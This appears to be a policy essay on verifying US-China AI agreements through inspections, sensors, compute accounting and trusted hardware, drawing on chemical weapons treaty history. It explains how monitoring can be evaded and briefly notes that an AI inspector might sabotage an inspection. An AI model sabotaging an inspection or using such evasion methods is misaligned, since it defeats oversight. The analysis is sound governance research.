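Coe and Vaynman's theory explains much of what happened in the chemical weapons talks, although they did not study them. Chemical weapons are easy to hide, so a ban needed intrusive inspections, which would have given inspectors access to bases and laboratories full of unrelated secrets. The theory may also explain why the United States was the first to ask for such inspections. American officials in the Cold War believed that their open society already gave Soviet spies an advantage, so they had more to gain from inspections than the Soviets did.

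It is harder to explain why governments signed the finished treaty. American intelligence agencies thought that a careful cheat could defeat a challenge inspection, which suggests that the monitoring fell short of the minimum. The minimum may have been low for the large powers, since many people concluded from the Gulf War that conventional weapons could do the same job as chemical ones. It was probably higher for Syria, which joined and kept some of its weapons.

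The model covers only information that would help a rival in a war or an arms race, so trade secrets and search warrants have no obvious place in it. That omission matters little for chemical weapons, because a stolen dye recipe would not have made the Soviet army stronger. In AI, a company's trade secrets may determine which country has the more powerful systems, so they are security secrets too.

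### What an inspector could learn at an AI site

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, applied the theory to AI in *Proving the Negative* (2026). He imagines an agreement under which the United States and China must declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation. To check compliance, a monitor might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. The answers could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its research.

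A short-notice inspection of an undeclared site could expose more than that. The table adds to Daley's list items inferred from what AI companies keep in their offices and data centers.

| Secret | How an inspector could learn it | American worry | Chinese worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Copying files from a server | Losing the strongest models, which their makers keep private | The same for private models, but little for those whose weights are already public |
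| Training methods | Reading code and experiment logs, or talking to engineers | Losing the lead that better methods give | Losing methods for doing more with fewer or weaker chips |
| Chip stocks | Counting racks and reading serial numbers | Showing a rival which sites would be worth sabotaging | Showing a shortage, or chips obtained despite American export controls |
| Military and intelligence work | Noticing guarded rooms, or which agencies use the machines | Revealing what the armed forces use AI for | The same |
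| Customers' data | Reading records of how people use a model | Exposing the files of companies and governments around the world | Exposing the files of Chinese firms and state bodies |

A model's weights are extremely valuable but fairly easy to protect from a visitor. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up about two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. But an inspector can't memorise that much data, so a host can protect the weights by keeping visitors' equipment away from the servers. A training method is much harder to protect, because the essential idea may take only a few sentences to explain, and an inspector who understands it can remember it.

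Recent disclosures by Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, suggest that such ideas are very valuable. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and not only to more computing power. He also said that laboratories usually keep their training figures secret for competitive reasons, and that Anthropic would lose something by publishing its own.

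Another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, published related evidence the same day in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). It discusses pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its makers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions. According to the summary in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), three OpenAI models had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. The difference came largely from the later training, and an outsider who counted chips or measured electricity would learn very little about how the company had done that training.

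### Why better algorithms make the trade-off worse

If better methods let a company train a leading model on fewer chips, a secret project using those methods would need less space and power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, relies on a single analysis for its claim that outsiders can detect a site with the power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Smaller sites may also be detectable, but that analysis doesn't establish the minimum detectable size.

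Ten thousand such chips, running at about 40 percent of their peak speed, perform roughly 4 × 10¹⸠operations a second. They would take about nine and a half months to perform 10²⁶ operations and about a month to perform 10²⁵, Anthropic's proposed new, lower threshold for regulation. A site slightly too small for outsiders to notice could therefore train a model on the scale of most of the 2026 Claude models within a year, if its engineers knew how.

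A forum post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the Anthropic figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring computing power. That may be a little too pessimistic, since McCandlish was speaking of "most" models, and a reply to the post points out that the strongest may have used more. But in Coe and Vaynman's terms, efficient methods make a secret project more likely to succeed and harder to see from outside, which raises the minimum openness an agreement needs. An inspector might also steal these methods, which lowers the maximum openness a country can accept. Chemical weapons never had this problem, because learning the recipe for a stealth coating brought a foreigner no closer to making nerve gas.

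### How each side guards its secrets

American companies restrict even evaluators whom they have invited. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made cuts. Outsiders can therefore look at such secrets without publishing them, but Anthropic chose these outsiders. A Chinese government inspector would work for a government that wants Anthropic's Chinese competitors to succeed.

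The US government worries about what Chinese companies can learn even from AI models that are sold openly. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reported that in September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Officials who consider that a serious loss would hardly want Chinese inspectors reading the training code itself. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). The two governments would therefore have trouble agreeing on what inspectors may do with what they learn.

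China has started to protect its own technology more closely. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) notes that the draft exempts technology that companies have made public, and that the commerce ministry expects most AI technology to stay freely exportable. Although the draft isn't about inspections, American inspectors who left a Chinese data center with notes on how its cluster worked might be exporting controlled technology, and Beijing would have to exempt them.

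### Private companies and search warrants

An offer to open only government sites to inspection, like Bush's in 1984, would miss most of the important American AI sites, because private companies own them. China's leading AI developers include private companies too, so Beijing would have less reason than Moscow had to call such a limit unequal. But Beijing could probably get inspectors into a company's site much faster than Washington could, because an American company can ask a court to block the inspection.

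No published study in this debate works through the American law in detail, but the chemical weapons precedent shows what the first obstacles would be. If the Senate again insisted on a criminal search warrant whenever an owner objects, Congress would first have to make it a crime to train a large model without declaring it. Officials would then need evidence of that crime at a particular building. High electricity use wouldn't be enough, because lawful data centers use a lot of electricity too.

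Ownership could complicate this further. One company may own the building, another the chips and a third the model, while thousands of customers have data on the machines. Under the rule for chemical inspections, officials need a separate warrant for each owner who objects. Congress could avoid much of this by requiring a licence for large training runs and making consent to inspection a condition of the licence, as Stockton's study suggested for licensees in 1992. Congress rejected a similar condition for defence contractors in 1998.

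Trade secrets would be a harder problem for AI than they were for chemical companies. A court hearing a chemical company's claim for compensation could put a price on a lost process for making a flame retardant, but it would struggle to price a training method worth a few months' lead over every competitor. Compensating the company also would not restore the country's lead.

The AI companies may again be more willing than the government. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026). Anthropic also planned to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams (Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the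 pace of AI development inside frontier labs*). Neither step commits a company to admitting inspectors from a rival state. The chemical industry went considerably further by supporting its treaty when the draft already included challenge inspections that nobody could refuse.

### Those who expect a severe obstacle

Daley thinks attempts to solve the problem can make it worse. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors may see, which leaves doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country then use that doubt to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better analysis doesn't reliably solve this, because AI tools that can spot a forbidden training run in records can also find other secrets in them. A rival can also store the records and examine them again years later with better tools.

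He compares this to the nuclear test ban talks of early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology. The treaty signed that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive inspection.

He explains persuasively how talks could fail, but he doesn't show that they must. He assumes that both countries want to avoid surprises, and he proposes joint tests of what monitoring methods detect and what information they leak.

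Others worry more about the politics than the technology. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical limits do, and does not address how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes any AI safety talks between them as vulnerable to worries about access, verification and security. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports critics' view that Beijing has long been deceptive in arms control and would use talks mainly to complain about export controls. At the one round held in Geneva in 2024, foreign ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation.

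Neutral inspectors would help only if both sides trusted them. Coe and Vaynman point out that the CIA penetrated UN inspection teams in Iraq and reportedly used their visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at his palaces and at the security service that guarded him. American officials took this as a sign of hidden weapons, but there were none. Chinese officials know this history and could reasonably ask who would be on an international team visiting Shenzhen.

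### Those who think governments can overcome it

An article in AI Frontiers proposes the most ambitious plan, "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could question staff, examine the hardware and read internal messages, code and records of computer use, but they couldn't change anything. The article argues that this needs no new technology, and that the lost secrets would matter less than people think because a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets anyway. Employees change jobs and share discoveries on company chat systems, and spies can bribe staff or break into networks.

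The Office of Technology Assessment made much the same argument about chemical trade secrets in 1993, and it was probably right. But Washington retreated to protect military secrets, not commercial ones. Pointing out that leaks are already common may not reassure officials whose job is to stop them. The speed of a leak also matters. If a rival needs a year of rumours and hacking to learn a method, its owner keeps a year's lead, but an inspector with access to the code could pass the method on in a week.

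The article's historical example is weaker than its argument about leaks. It cites the American and Russian inspectors who walked into each other's bases and counted nuclear warheads by hand, and concludes that inspectors could do the same with work logs in Silicon Valley and Shenzhen. But those inspectors worked under negotiated limits, and the missile treaty that began such visits became possible, according to Coe and Vaynman, only when Washington gave up "anytime anywhere" access. The precedent supports carefully limited inspections, which are nearly the opposite of inspecting a whole lab.

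More modest proposals avoid some of the difficulty. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that companies could share general technical measurements because leading firms in both countries probably know them already. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve after OpenAI had published its own, which shows that direct competitors can disclose something useful. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, finds some workable approaches for data centers but predicts severe political trouble over AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

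*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) brings together Chinese and Western researchers. It sets out several ways to check specific promises, and says that finding arrangements both countries would accept will take more research and testing. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), the nuclear policy analyst Ankit Panda similarly advises governments to avoid planning for the worst case and to start the technical work even if an agreement looks unlikely. That advice fits the chemical history, since Britain had tried out managed access before the United States had settled its own position.

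### Where the parallel may fail

Daley argues that if a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to accept monitoring, while the country behind might welcome it. American companies have the strongest models, so on this reasoning China should be asking for inspections and the United States refusing them, whereas in 1984 the United States wanted inspections for chemical weapons.

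But a weaker state may also want to hide how weak it is. In the 1930s the British Admiralty opposed arms inspections because they would expose dangerously low stocks of war material, which its minister called "the bareness of the cupboard". China might have the same worry about advanced chips, because American officials could aim their export controls more precisely if they knew exactly what it lacked. China also resisted strong challenge inspections in 1990 and welcomed the weaker American paper a year later, so its position in the AI race may not determine whether it accepts intrusive inspections.

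Fear of a common danger could help more. A government that made chemical weapons had little reason to fear that its own weapons would harm it. AI Frontiers argues that mass unemployment, AI-assisted terrorism or systems out of human control would hurt both countries, whichever of them built the AI. In Coe and Vaynman's model, such a fear would reduce the gain from cheating. In the faster case above, monitors needed an 88 percent chance of catching a secret project. If the gain from cheating falls from 100 to 60, they need only a 38 percent chance, and an agreement becomes possible again. These numbers are still invented. The shared fear would also have to outweigh each side's fear that the other will build powerful AI first and keep its advantage permanently.

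Domestic politics could also matter. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can lead rivals to take calculated risks on intensive verification, even when they expect deception. Gorbachev's acceptance of challenge inspection seems to fit this argument.

Governments could also avoid the problem by limiting only what they can see from outside. The great powers did this between the world wars, when they agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. The largest data centers are somewhat similar, since they too can be seen from outside. But more efficient training would gradually make a limit on them less useful, because more of the important work could move to smaller sites.

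The clearest difference is that neither government has offered the other anything like the open invitation, and none of the three steps described here requires either country to admit an inspector. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc (2026), *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Within a week the two governments had agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). In November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

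The two governments may see the trade-off in advance and never propose strong inspections. In that case there would be no retreat like the one over chemical weapons, and there might be no agreement either. But AI Frontiers suggests that the United States slow its own development and offer China a reciprocal audit. A president who expected Beijing to refuse could make that offer in a single speech, as Bush did in Geneva, without first having a practice team inspect an American laboratory.

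## Whether managed access could work at an AI data center

Managed access can work at a chemical site because inspectors usually don't need to see what the host wants to hide. At an AI data center, they may have to examine the same computation the host wants to protect. Some of the British techniques would still help, but inspectors would also need sensors and records in place before anyone made an accusation.

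### Looking for a banned training run

Suppose the United States and China ban undeclared training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations. One country declares that a hall of 20,000 H100 chips does only inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' questions. The other suspects that 5,000 of the chips are training a new model. At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips would reach the limit in about two months. Inspectors have to find out whether the chips are training a model without learning how it is designed.

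Inspectors would learn little by walking around a data hall, because a chip looks the same whatever it is computing. Covers over the racks would therefore hide less useful information from them than shrouds hide from chemical weapons inspectors looking for shells. But AI inspectors would need to know how many chips the hall holds to work out how much training it could do, so the host would have to let them count the chips, even if it hid the labels and wiring.

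Inspectors could learn more from the wiring. Chips that train one large model together constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out short pieces of text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast links inside the group and very slow links to everything else. Inspectors could check this arrangement without seeing any code, and it would probably need only minor changes to existing technology. It suits a hall that does only inference, but it would become less reliable if engineers got better at training large models over slow connections.

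Random selective access has an advantage here that it lacked at the British nuclear site, where something illegal could fit into one room. A large training run has to occupy many chips. If inspectors picked 10 of the 20,000 chips at random and could tell what each was doing, they would have a 94 percent chance of picking at least one of the 5,000 used for the training run. A cheat who used only 400 chips would escape that check about four times out of five, but would need two years to reach the limit.

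However, a host who saw which racks the inspectors had picked could move the job to other machines within minutes. Inspectors would need sensors on all the racks beforehand, so that they could choose afterwards which readings to examine.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson 2026) tested a sensor of this kind, a probe clamped around the power cable of a single Nvidia chip. Software learned the pattern of current that permitted work produces, without any examples of training. It then flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically about three seconds after the training began. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

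The software's weakness is that it has to learn from work done on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold. The sensor then missed every trace of a training job running alongside inference, and it raised no extra alarms to warn inspectors. The test also used one chip and a tiny model, and it did not include an operator who studied the detector and adjusted the disguise.

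A current probe might also reveal details of the model that the host wants to keep secret. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, note that other researchers have recovered details of a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic emissions. The host would therefore want the instrument to report only "alarm" or "no alarm", and the inspectors would need a reason to trust that report, as they would when X-raying a nuclear weapon.

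### What the host could do during the delay

Under the chemical treaty's timetable, an inspection can end up to eight and a half days after a government learns which site inspectors want to see. An operator can pause a training run, save it and resume it later, so a cheat would lose just over a week from a two-month project.

The saved model would be easy to move. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for one link at the edge of a data center. At that speed, the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take under three minutes to send out of the building. The extra data needed to resume training is several times larger but would still take less than an hour.

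Inspectors could tell whether the host had rewritten a log if they already held the log's hash. A hash is a short string computed from a file. It changes if anyone alters the file, but it doesn't reveal what is in it.

| Evidence | What the host could do before inspectors enter | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| The running job | Stop it in seconds and resume it after the visit | Sensors already on the racks |
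| The saved model | Copy it elsewhere and erase it within an hour | Earlier hashes of everything leaving the site |
| Job and customer logs | Delete or rewrite them | Hashes held outside the site |
| Past electricity use | Ask the power company to alter its records | A meter under joint control |
| Engineers' knowledge | Coach the engineers or send them away | Private interviews and protection for whistleblowers |

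A training run leaves nothing like the residues in a nerve agent factory. A challenge inspection modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention's would therefore probably miss cheating at this hall unless the two countries had already set up a way to record the hall's activity.

Inspectors would have an easier task at an undeclared site. If the agreement required governments to declare every large collection of AI chips, inspectors would only need to establish that the building held thousands of them. The host could cover almost everything else. It might try to remove the chips first. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so 10,000 chips would fill only about eight lorries. But the building would still have more than 10 megawatts of power supply and cooling with nothing connected to them.

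### Checking the logs by repeating the work

For the declared hall, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors check whether the unaccounted chip time is enough to allow a violation. Over 60 days, 20,000 chips provide 28.8 million chip-hours. If the declared jobs account for only 21.6 million, the remaining 7.2 million would be enough for 5,000 chips to train for the full 60 days.

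An operator could fill the gap with invented jobs, so inspectors have to check that the declared work took place. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to do this for scientists who train models. The scientist saves the model at regular points during training and publishes a hash of the saved files. A random draw that nobody could have predicted when the hashes were made then picks a few stretches of the run. A checker restores the saved model at the start of each stretch, repeats the training steps and compares the results. An operator who has made up part of a run can't know in advance which parts will be checked.

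Repeating the work exactly is difficult because fast training software produces slightly different numbers each time. *OVIG* (2026), another proposal for checking training, notes that forcing identical results can raise the cost or change how the training runs. The usual solution is to accept small differences, but inspectors must then set a margin too tight for a cheat to exploit.

They could also compare the declared work with the hall's electricity use. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation such a comparison could miss, as a share of the machine's capacity. If there is enough free chip time for the hidden work, the limit is:

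[*h*(*a* − *b*) + *s*] / *c*

Here *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, *a* and *b* are the most and the least energy one declared operation could take, *s* is the uncertainty about cooling, idle chips and other overheads, and *c* is the least energy a hidden operation could take. Operators can change the energy per operation by using a different number format or voltage. A cheat can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for something else.

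Measurements on A100 chips, an older Nvidia model, put the limit on hidden work at 1.16. The limit can exceed the machine's whole capacity because the hidden work might use a faster number format. Kimpson and colleagues also found a schedule that would hide at least 0.41. If inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose the tightest restrictions considered, the limit would fall to 0.059. Assuming the same shares applied to the 20,000-chip hall, and that all the hidden operations were useful for training, a cheat could reach 10²⁵ operations in two weeks at 0.41 but would need over three months at 0.059. A power meter is therefore weak evidence by itself but useful when inspectors can also repeat the declared work.

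### When the evidence is also the secret

An instrument that reports only listed chemicals could have protected the Pentagon's stealth materials in 1991, because those materials had nothing to do with nerve agent. At an AI data center, an inspector who wants to check a stretch of training by repeating it needs the code, the data used in that stretch and the model's weights. The host most wants to hide these things, and covering them would make the check impossible.

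How much sensitive information inspectors need depends on the rule they are checking. For a limit on the size of training runs, they need to learn only whether the total computing used is above or below the limit. Even that total is sensitive, since Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists computing and training information among the things the company can't publish. But a yes-or-no answer could protect the exact figure if inspectors can't keep changing the question. Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 1,024 possibilities, so an inspector who could choose a new threshold each time could soon work out the total quite precisely. The two governments would therefore have to set the questions in the treaty.

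Rules about what a model can do or how its makers may train it are much harder to check this way. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the same chips can train medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors therefore have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas chemical inspectors mainly have to establish whether a substance is present.

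Scher suggests having an AI system read a company's code and report only whether the code breaks the rules. His example of a finding is that the code contains a new training algorithm. A rival would learn from that alone that the company had discovered something worth stealing. He also warns that someone might trick the AI system or that the system might try to sabotage the inspection.

### Computers that both sides trust

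Most of the proposed solutions let a computer examine the secret so that no foreign inspector has to. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that people can't be made to forget what they have seen, whereas programmers can write software that keeps nothing and releases only a result. Both governments can read the software before it runs. Harack proposes a sequence like this:

1. The operator does its work in its own data center, on equipment that makes hashes the other side can rely on.
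2. It later brings the original data to a highly secure neutral data center that both sides oversee.
3. Computers there check the data against the hashes, to establish that the operator has brought the real data.
4. They run the tests and release only the results.

Harack also wants the inspecting side to be able to keep its test material secret. An operator who knew the tests could prepare a model to pass them, and a test for knowledge of biological weapons might itself contain dangerous information. But a host would be wary of letting a rival put secret questions to its best model, so the two sides would need to strictly limit how much each result could reveal.

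Parts of managed access already work between parties that broadly trust each other. OpenMined, a nonprofit, ran a demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in which the participants inspected shared code and ran it on private data from several organisations. Such checks can use confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that keeps data hidden while the chip works on it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models but wouldn't rely on it against a determined attack by the United States or China.

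*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses similar protected hardware to check training without exposing a proprietary model. The hardware loads one block of the model's layers at a time, checks the data against recorded hashes and repeats the training steps. This reduces how much work the hardware has to repeat, but both governments would still have to trust it.

The host and the inspectors might not trust any chip the other had supplied. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that found no single method of checking a chip's design and manufacture sufficient against a highly capable opponent. Their design does not rely on a processor that both sides trust. Devices on every cable entering or leaving a data center would hash the traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes and could later demand the data behind a random selection of them. A simple optical splitter would let the host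 see everything sent to the inspectors. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record.

The device is meant to stop anyone who trains a banned model inside the building from secretly sending the results out by cable. It would not prevent the training itself, and the two countries would still need guards or cameras to stop someone from carrying out a drive. Nobody had built a demonstration version when the design appeared in June 2026, though Cankaya and colleagues expected one to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

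Zero-knowledge proofs are a mathematical alternative that could in principle show that a computation followed the rules without revealing anything else. According to *OVIG*, they are still too expensive and difficult to use routinely for large training runs.

*Verification for International AI Governance* rates rules on data center computations as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. Its forecast allows for secretive governments and rapid improvements in algorithms, but depends on states paying for equipment that doesn't yet exist. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise expect that cheats could get round the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. The work from 2026 is encouraging about individual parts, but it doesn't include a trial of a complete system against a government trying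 to cheat.

Inspectors could start sooner with older methods. Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could provide some assurance with little preparation, although they can't say how well these methods would work if staff are loyal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as usable now, but says the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible.

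These limitations favour an agreement that relies on constant monitoring and uses inspections to follow up anomalies. An article in War on the Rocks proposes a joint secretariat that would compare records of chip use with inventories and request managed access when something looked wrong. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further by letting certain anomalies trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation. That might avoid the political reluctance that has kept the chemical treaty's challenge inspections unused. But false alarms would send inspectors into innocent companies. Kimpson's test of a single chip had one false alarm in 8.8 hours, a rate that would produce far too many across thousands of chips.

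### What AI companies let evaluators see in late 2026

American AI companies have begun to give outsiders unusually deep access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR sent a team of six and that Anthropic cannot veto its conclusions.

This arrangement resembles managed access in one important way. Anthropic could redact METR's reports, and it cut heavily from the one on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but METR could list the kinds of evidence affected and publish criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

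Readers still have to trust METR, because they can't examine the missing evidence. In November the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic could not give the committee the full report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

OpenAI set tighter conditions. In November it announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its pilot. Transluce's staff, whom OpenAI has to approve, get six weeks on site with a handful of models. They can ask to see more, but OpenAI decides. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions.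 The unredacted findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce wrote that this was "not comparable" to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than his promise. Apollo Research got a longer pilot, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses the right to explain publicly what limits the team worked under. Similarly, inspectors under the chemical treaty must report how much access they received.

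These agreements show that companies will let outsiders study sensitive work if they can choose the people and control what is published, but they are weak evidence of how a company would treat inspectors it had not chosen. A month before the October announcement, SE Gyges (2026) objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority at any time and that their staff had close social ties. The criticism is fair if METR is supposed to act as a regulator, but that control and those ties probably also help explain why Anthropic was willing to give METR access.

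A Chinese inspector would arrive because Beijing suspected a violation, and the company couldn't dismiss the inspector for asking unwelcome questions. It could sue METR over a leak but would have little hope of suing an official who had returned to China. Redacting the published report would not help much either, because the inspector would still remember the secrets.

International civil servants might be more acceptable, but they could also leak secrets. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the chemical and nuclear agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector qualified to understand a company's training methods could expect job offers from its competitors.

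A neutral data center would reduce this danger, because inspectors would see only the results. But an American company would have to send its code and training data to a building that China helped run. Anthropic has refused to give a British parliamentary committee even the missing parts of a report.
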